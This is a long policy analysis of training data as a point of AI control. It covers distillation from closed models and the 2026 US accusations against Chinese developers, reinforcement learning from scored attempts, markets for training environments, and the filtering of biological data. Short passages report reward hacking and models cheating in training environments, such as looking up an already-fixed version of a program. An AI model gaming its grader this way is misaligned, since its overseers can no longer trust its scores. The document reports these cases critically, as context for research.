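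Distillation from a closed model tests whether anyone can exclude others from data under conditions that strongly favour the owner. Unlike a newspaper that sends its pages to anonymous visitors, a company that sells access to a model has accounts and payment records, sees every request and answer, and can cut a customer off. It can also refuse a whole country, as Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, refuses China. Nobody else can supply the model's answers without the company's agreement, so the company resembles ASML more closely than any other supplier of training text does.

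Once a model's answer has left the company's servers, it is ordinary text. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service restrict customers from using outputs to build competing models, but those terms bind only the customers who accepted them, and American law gives no copyright in text that a machine wrote on its own. Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, is not illegal in itself, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one of those papers, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model in 2024, then translated them and assembled 10,750 examples to train one of Alibaba's Qwen models, without needing to consult o1 again.

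### The allegations of 2026

OpenAI told a congressional committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek was using distillation to "free-ride" on American work. On the same day, Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at Gemini's reasoning, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. Later that month, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of holding over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The requests concentrated on coding, reasoning and using software tools.

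In June, Anthropic made a bigger accusation in a letter to two senators. It said operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, The Standard of Hong Kong reported. Alibaba did not immediately respond.

All these counts come from the accuser. SCSP, an American think tank that favours a firmer response, warns in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* that nobody has verified them independently. Anthropic attributed the February campaigns using network addresses, account information and help from other companies. Outsiders can't see such records in the detail that Anthropic can, and the records don't show what a customer did with the answers afterwards.

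The finished models might provide better evidence. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), Sander, Fernandez and colleagues showed that when a provider hides a statistical watermark in its model's answers, a model fine-tuned on those answers retains a trace of it. With access to the fine-tuned model, they could detect the trace with very high confidence even when only 5% of the training text was watermarked. Anthropic's February post includes no such evidence. Without a watermark, a resemblance between two models proves little. DeepSeek said in its 2025 *Nature* paper on R1 that it had not intentionally added synthetic data when training the base model, but that some of the web pages it had collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

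The amount of text is small by pre-training standards. If exchanges average 2,000 tokens, 16 million of them contain 32 billion tokens, about 0.2% of Llama 3.1 405B's training data. The text would take up 128 gigabytes and fit on a memory stick. At an assumed price of $15 per million tokens, it would have cost about half a million dollars.

The NSA, CISA and FBI backed the accusations in September, when they jointly published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory to American developers. They said DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation the core of the companies' development.

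At least one part of the advisory can't be right as worded. The agencies list the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, and they date R1 to early 2025. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out that September. Both came out after the period the agencies give, and neither could have helped train a model released months earlier. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. The mistake is careless, especially since readers can't see the evidence and have to trust the agencies, but it doesn't show that the wider accusation is false.

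The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. By Anthropic's count and under the assumptions above, DeepSeek's exchanges with Claude would have cost about $4,500 at list price. The data from all providers surely cost more. But the published figure leaves out a larger cost, which is what American companies spent to build the models that generated the data. No customer pays that in full.

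Sources disagree about how much distillation has contributed to Chinese models' progress. One American official told Reuters that it was the main reason Chinese models had caught up, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers said it was one of several factors, including better engineering. Moonshot has attributed the gains in its Kimi K3 model to a new architecture and denied that they came from distillation, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). The agencies say K3 trained on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. But Fable 5 was released in June 2026 and was unavailable from 12 June until 1 July, and American officials were already discussing K3 in July. Any such data must have been added late in K3's development, when most of its abilities were probably in place.

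SCSP charts the gap between the best American and Chinese models on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks. The gap fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then widened to about 9 by November 2025. Most of the sixteen months of narrowing came before the campaigns that the agencies describe, though earlier campaigns may have gone unrecorded. SCSP cautions that the convergence doesn't show what caused it.

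China has rejected the claims and threatened countermeasures if the United States uses them to contain China's AI industry, as Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports. At a meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese regulators defended distillation as a standard technique. According to the Reuters review, they said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no firm commitments. Critics point out that the American companies trained on other people's work without permission, and that Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion over pirated books only months before it made its first accusation. Thinking Machines, an American developer, reportedly used Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and other models to write early training data for its Inkling model. Anyone may do that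 with K2.5, because Moonshot published its weights.

### What the American government has done

The US government spent most of 2026 describing the problem of distillation. On 22 April, a House committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would require the government to identify the organisations responsible within 180 days and publish their names, and would allow but not require sanctions. The next day, the White House issued a memorandum that promised to share information with American developers and explore ways to hold foreign ones accountable. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which supports sanctions, concedes that neither step imposed any penalties and that the public record did not show how central distillation was to any Chinese laboratory. Asia Times reported that Michael Kratsios, who signed the memorandum, acknowledged in it that distilled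 models don't match the full performance of the original.

The most drastic action of the year came on 12 June. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer in response. The government's stated reason for the order was a suspected way round Fable 5's safeguards, not distillation, according to The Standing's *Commerce Department forces Anthropic to disable two AI models* (2026). The department withdrew the order at the end of the month, after what Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called an evaluation of "diversion risks", and access returned on 1 July.

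The episode shows that a government can cut off a closed model almost at once, which it could never do with a web archive. But this power is crude. The order shut out everybody, presumably because Anthropic had no reliable way to separate foreign users from American ones at short notice. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, noted in July that the government has since returned to letting companies decide whom to serve. It argues that controls on named companies and countries quickly fall behind because corporate structures change faster than the lists.

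In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced an investigation and said the government might impose sanctions or add foreign organisations to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to them. By mid-October, the government had listed nobody over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). The September advisory recommended that American companies look for suspicious patterns of use, share what they found with one another, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. Altered answers could also reach honest customers whom a company suspects by mistake. Companies have been slow to share information because they worry that sharing it with competitors might break antitrust law.

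The binding rule that came in November was about chips. On 16 November, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule requiring operators of certain overseas data centres to have a licence before they rent large amounts of advanced computing power to companies based in China (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Operators that already serve such customers must have permission by 17 February 2027 to continue. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach three more bills to the annual defence package. All three restrict chips or the machines that make them, and the distillation bill is not among them.

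### Distillation and chip controls

Anthropic argues that distillation undermines export controls, because a developer short of chips can acquire abilities from a model trained on someone else's chips. It also argues that distillation strengthens the case for the controls, because distilling at scale takes advanced chips too, so a country with fewer of them can do less of it. Anthropic has long supported export controls and competes with the companies it accuses.

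The first half of the argument is sound. The second depends on which part of the work one counts. Fine-tuning a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B on 32 billion tokens takes

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (32 × 10⁹) ≈ 7.8 × 10²² FLOP

or 0.2% of its pre-training compute. A thousand H100s could do it in a little over two days, and chip controls will hardly prevent that. But the developer first needs a strong base model to fine-tune, and often adds a long stage of reinforcement learning afterwards. Those steps still take a great many chips.

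How much distillation weakens chip controls therefore depends on what the controls are for. It seriously undermines controls meant to keep Chinese developers a fixed distance behind American ones. It matters much less if the aim is to find out who is pre-training the largest models and be able to stop them, because those runs still need large clusters. A small group that fine-tunes an open model on distilled answers escapes both kinds of control.

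The leak counts more against data controls than against chip controls. Anthropic had one product to protect, full records of its use, a strong commercial motive and a ban on Chinese customers, yet by its own count it still lost about 45 million exchanges. Every developer in a country can train on the same file of answers. Once someone releases a distilled model with open weights, others can distil from that model instead. Just Security cites research that describes this second wave of copying among Chinese laboratories and finds that controls on named companies can't easily reach it. Tom's Hardware adds that developers have bought logs of legitimate customers' conversations with American models, which a provider can hardly prevent by screening its customers.

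Still, the owner of a closed model can withhold new answers in a way that the owner of a web page can't. Each new model makes the old answers less valuable, so a rival has to keep collecting new ones. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to it within 24 hours. Refusing access for a few months can be worth a lot, even if the owner can never take back the older answers.

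There is some evidence that refusal works. An unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), another Reuters report, said that Z.AI missed its November date for GLM-5.5, a model designed with about 3 trillion parameters, partly because American safeguards against distillation had improved. The same article suggests that losing compute would hurt more. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing power. These accounts are anonymous, and companies under pressure may have reasons to exaggerate or play down the harm. But they fit what Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA, which is that limits on distillation mostly affect the later stages of training and the updates released between flagship models, while limits on compute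 affect the large pre-training runs that flagships depend on.

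## Data a system generates by acting and being scored

A developer that distils a closed model depends on the model's owner for continued access. It can avoid even that dependence if its system produces its own training data by attempting tasks, receiving scores and learning from them. This process, called reinforcement learning, can continue long after the developer runs out of useful text. It takes a lot of computing power and also needs an environment for the system to act in, a way to score the results and, for language models, a capable model to start from.

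### Acting, scoring and updating

The system acts, for instance by moving a chess piece or writing a solution to a problem. An environment, such as the rules of chess or a computer that runs code, determines what happens next. A grader turns the outcome into a score, and the learning program adjusts the system's parameters to make high-scoring actions more likely. The updated system then tries again. Its new attempts always reflect what it can and can't do at that moment, whereas a system eventually learns little more from a fixed dataset.

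*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese developer's paper on its reasoning models, describes a common way to calculate the update. The model writes 16 answers to the same question, and each answer gets

advantage = (its score − the group's average score) ÷ the standard deviation of the group's scores

Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and 4 of the 16 are correct. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The update makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, no answer is better than the others and the model learns nothing from the question. The tasks therefore have to be ones the model solves only some of the time.

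### AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from Google's DeepMind, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi without seeing any human games. It began with random parameters and played against itself. Before each move, it searched ahead by simulating 800 continuations, using its neural network to suggest moves and estimate who was winning. At the end of the game, the rules determined the score: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss. Training then adjusted the network to predict that score and to suggest the moves that the search had favoured. Because the search usually finds better moves than the network suggests on its own, the network could keep improving by imitating the search.

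AlphaZero is often cited to show that generating experience mostly takes compute. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), Silver, Hubert and colleagues used 5,000 of Google's first-generation AI chips to generate games and 64 second-generation chips to train on them. The version published in *Science* in December 2018, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, also reports 5,000 chips for generating games, but only 16 for training. It lists the training time for Go as 13 days instead of 34 hours, so the team had probably repeated the runs. In both versions, about 99% of the chips were producing data. The two generations of chip aren't directly comparable, so this isn't exactly the share of computation that went into producing data.

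The 2017 figures for chess are at least consistent with one another. The program played 44 million training games in nine hours, which gives

5,000 chips × 32,400 seconds ÷ 44 million games ≈ 3.7 seconds of chip time per game

At the reported 40 milliseconds per move, that allows about 92 moves, counting both players, which is a plausible length for a chess game. The same games would have taken nearly four days with 500 chips and more than five weeks with 50, while withholding every recorded human game would have made no difference.

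In the 2018 tests, AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program, and lost six. But Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each type of game, and *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. AlphaZero also had perfect knowledge of the rules, so it could work out the result of every move and who had won, which is possible in very few jobs outside board games.

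### Language models that learn from checked answers

DeepSeek used the same loop to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero in written reasoning. Training started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, the pre-trained version of the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek gave the model no examples of how to reason, only problems in mathematics, programming and logic with answers a program could check. To earn a reward, a mathematical answer had to match the known one, and code had to pass a set of tests. A second reward, with equal weight, was for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right format.

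Its score on the 2024 AIME competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% when it took the most common of 16 answers. Over the same period its answers grew much longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches.

R1-Zero was much less useful outside this kind of problem. It mixed English and Chinese in the same answer, was hard to read, and did poorly at writing and general questions. To turn it into a product, DeepSeek went back to collected data, training the finished R1 on thousands of conversational examples and other fine-tuning data. DeepSeek also trained reward models, which score another model's answers, on 66,000 helpfulness comparisons and 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe.

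Even R1-Zero depended on people for its questions and their correct answers. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) removed that dependence by having one model both set and solve the tasks. The model writes a short program and an input, and the programming language Python runs the program to get the output. The task is valid only if the program runs without errors, avoids certain risky software packages and gives the same output twice. The model then has to work out the program, an input or the output from the other two, and Python checks its answer.

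The model also gets a reward for setting useful tasks:

task reward = 1 − the solver's success rate, or 0 if the solver always or never succeeds

A task earns a reward of 0.75 if the solver succeeds in a quarter of its attempts, and nothing if the solver always or never succeeds. The process started from a single program that returns its input, and Zhao and colleagues say it could have started without that program.

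Training raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on standard coding and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4. That was 1.8 points above the best comparable model, which was trained on 57,000 problems that people had selected. Most of the gain was in mathematics, where the score rose from 23.9 to 39.1 even though this training used only programs.

The results depended heavily on the starting model. Gains grew with size, from 5.7 points for a 3-billion-parameter version to 13.2 for one with 14 billion. Llama 3.1 8B gained only 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 it gained from training on human-selected problems. The "zero data" in the paper's subtitle refers only to the reinforcement learning. All these models had already learned from an enormous amount of human text and code.

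| System | Starting point | Source of tasks | Source of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Random parameters | Games against itself | Rules of the game |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | DeepSeek-V3-Base | Collected questions | Known answers and code tests |
| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5 or Llama 3.1 | The model itself | Python |

### The era of experience

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, expect data of this kind to "dwarf the scale of human data" used in today's systems. Silver led the AlphaZero work, and Sutton helped found reinforcement learning. They argue that developers have used, or soon will use, most of the human data that could improve a strong system. They also argue that imitating people can't produce discoveries that no person has made, and that any fixed method of writing synthetic data will fall behind as the system improves.

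The best example in "Welcome to the Era of Experience" is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated another hundred million by working with software that checks proofs. Only about one proof in a thousand therefore came from people. That supports the paper's prediction that data generated this way will exceed human data in volume, but it doesn't show that AlphaProof could have managed without the human proofs.

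The same objection applies to both language cases. It is a good objection to the claim that human data has become unnecessary, but it matters much less for governance. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta have published the weights of the models that R1-Zero and Absolute Zero started from, so anyone can start from the same models. A regulator could still try to keep new, stronger base models out of circulation, but those models are scarce mainly because of the compute needed to train them.

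Scoring is a more serious limit. Silver and Sutton concede that earlier game-playing systems never moved from simulations with one precise reward to open-ended real-world problems. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that learned graders (reward models) are a poor substitute for exact ones because, in long training runs, the model finds answers that score well but aren't good. This is called reward hacking. DeepSeek used no reward models for reasoning tasks, and in R1's final round of reinforcement learning it used them only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps.

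Researchers have been extending self-play to harder settings in 2026. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) concerns long tasks whose reward can be split into parts that software can check. It cites recent systems for searching the web and reading long documents, as well as Propose, Solve, Verify, which relies on formal verification (a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification). These tasks are more varied than chess, but much of the work still depends on finding something that software can check. *CPMobius* (2026), which trains a model without outside data by pairing a "coach" with a "player", warns that such methods can still collapse or become repetitive, and are sensitive to rewards that don't match the real goal.

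*From RLVR to RLSVR* (2026) tries to work around the lack of a grader for tasks such as creative writing by turning them into a game. The software secretly makes one player the spy, and the players vote on whom they suspect. The software can easily score the votes because it assigned the role. Players also earn more when fewer others suspect them. The method avoids a human or learned judge, but it rewards writing that escapes suspicion, which is not necessarily good writing.

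### How much compute goes into reinforcement learning

R1-Zero's training had 10,400 steps with 512 attempts each, or about 5.3 million attempts. If they averaged 8,000 tokens, which is an assumption, then writing them and learning from them took roughly

(2 + 6) × (37 × 10⁹) × (5.3 × 10⁶ × 8,000) ≈ 1.3 × 10²² FLOP

or 0.4% of the compute used to pre-train the base model. The share of chip time would be higher. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, assumes that chips reach 5 to 20% of their peak speed in reinforcement learning, compared with 15 to 35% in pre-training, because so much of the work is generating text.

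The share has grown a lot since then, at least for some developers. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, disclosed that it used more compute on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than had gone into pre-training the base model, according to *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) by Digital Applied, a marketing firm. The article claims that the same is now true of leading developers in general, but this one example is not enough to show that. Reinforcement learning can also more easily exceed pre-training in compute when the base model is small. Still, other sources suggest a wider shift. Kantrowitz (2026) reports in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* that Scale AI, a data supplier, now works mostly on reinforcement learning. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes a broad shift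 in effort from pre-training to reinforcement learning.

Learning from scores is less efficient than learning from text. In pre-training, the model gets a correct answer to learn from at every token, while a right-or-wrong score provides at most one bit of information about an attempt that may run to thousands of tokens. If only 2% of attempts succeed, each score provides about 0.14 bits on average. A developer that replaces text with scored attempts therefore depends more on chips, which should help a government that controls them.

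Reinforcement learning uses a lot of compute, but part of it could be harder to find than a pre-training cluster. Attempts don't depend on one another, so a developer could generate them at many separate sites, while pre-training is much easier with all the chips wired together. DeepSeek generated 8,192 attempts at a time and made 16 updates from them, so a distant site would have needed new parameters only 650 times during the run. At one byte per parameter, sending all 671 billion takes about nine minutes over a 10-gigabit connection, so the 650 transfers would take four days in total. Each site would need at least nine H100s to hold the model, but not thousands.

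### What a regulator could withhold

Anyone can look up the rules of chess, download Python for free, and copy proof checkers and test suites, which are ordinary software. Sets of questions with known answers are small datasets, which are also easy to copy. The system's attempts never leave the developer's computers, so regulators have no seller to license and no website to block.

The most promising target may be the market for training environments. These are software packages in which a language model can practise tasks, such as repairing a program or filling in a spreadsheet, each with a grader. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment start-ups and AI developers for an Epoch AI newsletter. Specialised start-ups build many of the environments, and older data suppliers such as Mercor and Surge now sell them too. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, says developers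 outsource much of this work because copying websites and applications takes a lot of routine programming.

Good environments are expensive. Contracts often cost six or seven figures per quarter. A copy of a simple website costs about $20,000, while a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost $300,000. Most single tasks cost between $200 and $2,000. Vendors also sell exclusive rights for four or five times the normal price, so they can evidently keep an environment from a customer's rivals, at least for a while. A government could use that control by requiring a licence to sell environments for, say, chemistry or hacking to foreign developers.

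This would probably delay a determined developer more than stop it. An environment is software, so a buyer can copy it. A vendor could keep the environment on its own servers and let customers connect, which would give the vendor the kind of control that the owner of a closed model has. But developers can also build their own environments. One founder told Barber and Denain that developers had recently been doing substantially more of this work in-house, partly to keep their priorities confidential. Some environments are also open to anyone through a public hub run by Prime Intellect, an American start-up.

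A rival would find high-quality environments hard to replace. Interviewees said that the best environments take many rounds of correction because models keep finding ways to cheat. In one example, a model that was supposed to fix a bug looked up later versions of the program, where someone had already fixed it. Managing enough skilled people to write and check the tasks was the main bottleneck. A developer cut off from the best vendors would waste more of its compute on bad tasks. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* makes a similar case for buying fewer, better tasks, although Mechanize sells environments and would benefit if developers took its advice.

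Spending on environments is still small compared with spending on chips. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year, and a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research and development compute in 2026. They also cite an estimate from Mechanize that training uses about $2,400 of compute per task, which is more than most tasks cost to buy.

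### Experience that needs the physical world

Silver and Sutton want future systems to learn from the world. They imagine a health assistant that learns from its user's heart rate and sleep, and a scientific system that operates a robotic arm in a laboratory. Rewards would come from measurements, such as the strength of a new material, instead of a person's opinion of the proposed material. This would solve part of the scoring problem but make the system depend on things that someone owns and can refuse to share.

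The difference in speed is very large. Suppose one system practises in a simulator and another has to run experiments in a wet lab, a laboratory that handles chemicals or living cells, and each needs as many attempts as R1-Zero made. The first developer can finish sooner by adding chips. If an automated laboratory runs 1,000 experiments a day, the second developer needs

5.3 million ÷ 1,000 ≈ 5,300 days, or more than 14 years

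Ten such laboratories would cut this to about a year and a half, but adding laboratories does not make cells grow faster. If the system needs 100 rounds, each round depends on the previous one, and each result takes three days, the work takes 300 days however many robots or chips the developer has.

A laboratory on that scale also needs a building, staff, equipment, regular deliveries and often safety permits. Its owner can turn customers away, and a government can inspect it or suspend its licence. Physical experiments are rivalrous too, because a machine running one developer's samples can't run another's at the same time. In these respects they are more like chips than text, and they may be the best case for treating the source of data as a chokepoint.

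The advantage is smaller in practice than these figures suggest. A model that has already read the scientific literature might need thousands of experiments instead of millions, and an ordinary laboratory could run those without attracting attention. An inspector would see the experiments but not whether anyone is training an AI system on the results. Once recorded, the results can leak like any other data. Developers can also replace some of the physical work with simulation. Silver and Sutton suggest a materials simulator as one source of rewards, and their list of tasks mastered in simulation includes handling a Rubik's cube. Regulators keep the advantage only where simulators are poor, as they still are for much of biology.

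Robots are in between. An arm that tries to pick up an object every ten seconds makes 8,640 attempts a day, so a thousand arms would match R1-Zero's total in less than a day. A warehouse with a thousand robot arms would be hard to hide, though it would look much like any other automated warehouse.

A few companies get training data from their live users that rivals can't easily copy. Cursor, for example, can build training tasks from what programmers do in its product, though regulators can reach it through privacy law. Website owners can also refuse to let AI systems practise on their sites. Barber and Denain report that Amazon has blocked most AI agents and sued Perplexity over a shopping tool. But a developer that only wants its system to learn how to shop can pay for a copy of a shopping site. The copy has no real customers, so the system can't learn from it what people will buy, but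 it can learn where to click.

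## Where control of data may work better than control of chips

Chip controls are weak against small specialised models that are dangerous because of what they have learned, as Sastry and colleagues acknowledge. A government worried about such models might do better to control the data used to train them. Researchers have developed this idea furthest in biology, where useful data often comes from slow and expensive laboratory work. Developers of general models have tried the related approach of removing dangerous text before training.

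### Small models that need particular data

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained models on the sequences of proteins in much the same way that developers train language models on text. Their largest model had 3 billion parameters and read about 315 billion tokens, so the usual rule gives

6 × (3 × 10⁹) × (315 × 10⁹) ≈ 5.7 × 10²¹ FLOP

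This is about 1,800 times less than the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵. Before it was revoked, Executive Order 14110 tried to address this by setting a reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, compared with 10²⁶ for other models. The largest protein model would have fallen below even the lower threshold. The order also relied partly on data, because officials had to know what a model was trained on to tell which threshold applied.

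If only a small part of the data is dangerous and the government can identify it, controlling that part would affect far fewer harmless research projects than a much lower compute threshold would.

### The Biosecurity Data Level framework

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting biological data into five tiers by how much it could help an AI system gain dangerous abilities. The paper argues that computing power and code are now widely accessible, while good biological data still takes money and expertise to produce.

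| Tier | Kind of data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | The vast majority of biological data | Unrestricted, with optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General data on viruses of animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
| BDL-2 | Data on the traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Verified identity |
| BDL-3 | Data on the traits of viruses likely to infect people | Approval of each use |
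| BDL-4 | Data on changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous to people | Screening in advance |

The names resemble laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales don't correspond. The strictest controls apply mainly to functional data, which records a pathogen's genetic sequence together with traits such as how easily it spreads. Bloomfield and colleagues expect this data to matter most because living things are too complex for a model to predict such traits reliably from sequences alone.

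The rules would cover only newly created data, and most biological sequences are already public. Scientists would classify a project before they started collecting data, and a committee would review the classification by a fixed deadline. This would make datasets easier to detect, because the committee would learn about them before they existed.

To use data in the top two tiers, researchers would work in a trusted research environment, a secure computer system that holds the data and lets approved users run their programs on it. Users can take out only results that pass a check. England's OpenSAFELY already works this way with health records. When researchers train a model on the most hazardous data, the system would also stop them from taking out the model's parameters, since these could contain much of what the model learned from the data.

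This arrangement makes data much more excludable, because users never receive a copy. But it needs secure computing power at the scale of AI training, and Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that existing secure environments are unproven for large training runs. They want the US Congress to fund a shared platform so that small laboratories can comply. Control of the data would therefore depend partly on whoever runs the chips, as it would in Chan and colleagues' proposal for a public data trust.

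An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules, which would apply to private companies as well as to scientists with government grants. Researchers could appeal its decisions. These provisions respond to problems with existing controls on human genetic data. Committees at the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, can take months to decide on a request, and applicants have little chance to appeal. The board would also lift restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a serious outbreak, because sharing data quickly can save lives. That exception is sensible, but the data would stay public after the outbreak ended.

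### How strong the evidence is

Bloomfield and colleagues rely partly on two models whose developers deliberately left out viral data. ESM3, a protein model, did noticeably worse on tests related to viruses when viral proteins were excluded. Evo 2, a DNA model, did poorly on tests involving human viruses after its developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect people and other complex organisms. *The time window before biological AI spreads*, a commentary on the governance of such models, also concludes from Evo 2 that the composition of the dataset is one of the things that determine a model's abilities.

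Maiwald and colleagues tested this more systematically by training otherwise identical models with and without viral proteins, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Filtering made every model worse at predicting viral sequences and left predictions for other proteins almost unchanged. In a second test, filtering lowered the average correlation between the largest model's predictions and laboratory measurements for viral proteins by 0.124, where 1 is perfect agreement. Larger models lost more, mainly because the unfiltered versions improved faster with size.

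The second result is less secure than the average suggests. Most of the drop came from one family of viruses, the only one for which Maiwald and colleagues could be confident of any drop. They trained each model only once, and their tests measure skill at prediction, not the ability to cause harm. Maiwald and one of the colleagues, Crook, also helped write the framework, so this is not a fully independent check.

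The experiments also didn't test the data that the proposal would control most strictly. They removed sequences, most of which are already public and would stay public under the new rules. The strictest controls would fall on new functional data, and the experiments don't show how much that data adds. Bloomfield and colleagues call the tiers hypotheses and say the framework would need revision if models could generalise well enough from large amounts of sequence data. They also note that several models already predict how well viruses will thrive without any functional data.

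The evidence on generalisation is mixed so far. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some groups of viruses from the training data, the loss in performance was mostly limited to those groups, which suggests that models need data on the particular viruses. But models trained without any viral proteins still got better at the laboratory comparison as they got larger. On viral proteins, they improved about 36% as much as unfiltered models did, with a wide margin of error (13 to 60%). On other proteins, they improved 99% as much. If larger models learn to fill in more of what is missing, restrictions on data will become less useful.

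### Reception

*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) was published in *Science* as a companion to the proposal. Some coverage exaggerated the proposal's support. Newsmax's *Scientists* (2026) reported that more than 100 researchers were warning about public biological data and linked them to the article, which has twelve authors. The larger group had endorsed data controls in general, but not the proposal's five tiers, after a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering.

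According to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), the *Science* authors want most biological data to stay open and are mainly concerned about specialised models, not ordinary chatbots. Jassi Pannu, one of the authors, complained that developers have no expert-backed list of risky datasets and have to decide for themselves what to exclude. A January report from NTI, an American security organisation, proposes similar controls for the models, restricting access to biological AI tools according to their risk. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) compares that report with the *Science* article.

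Governments also have good reasons to make biological data easier to use. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) predicts that biological AI will keep depending on large datasets. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity*, the report urged the United States to collect more data suitable for AI while watching for datasets that could create new risks. The report found no known dataset that could train a model to design a completely new virus. That finding is already dated, because Bloomfield and colleagues cite work from later in 2025 that used genome models to design new viruses that infect bacteria.

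*Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* (Judd, May 2026) still described the American government's biological data as ungoverned. It proposed replacing agencies' separate agreements with a single tiered system, and running a pilot programme to make data from different agencies available together. The proposed pilot shows that a government can tighten access rules while making the data more useful to those who get it.

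Funding conditions may be the quickest way to start. Bloomfield and colleagues would prefer a law that binds everyone, but they suggest that if Congress is slow, NIH could write the first rules, as it did for research on human subjects. Most of the data in the higher tiers comes from the United States, according to *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity*, an interview with Pannu and Bloomfield. So American rules could cover much of the supply at first, although laboratories elsewhere could produce similar data later.

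### Removing dangerous text from general models

A general language model learns from too many sources for anyone to control access to all of them, but its developer can still search the training data for dangerous material and remove it.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this on language models with 6.9 billion parameters, trained on 550 billion tokens. It used harmless biology questions as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The stricter of two filters removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. The other filter sent such documents to a small classifier in the final stage, so that it could keep the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

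The effect of filtering was hard to measure because a model can beat chance on the standard test without knowing the subject. Each question has four answers, and always choosing the longest scores 46%, compared with 25% for guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a version in which the model assigns a probability to each choice without seeing the others. Filtered models did no better than chance on that version. They did better when they could compare the choices, though still worse than the unfiltered model. The researchers found no loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

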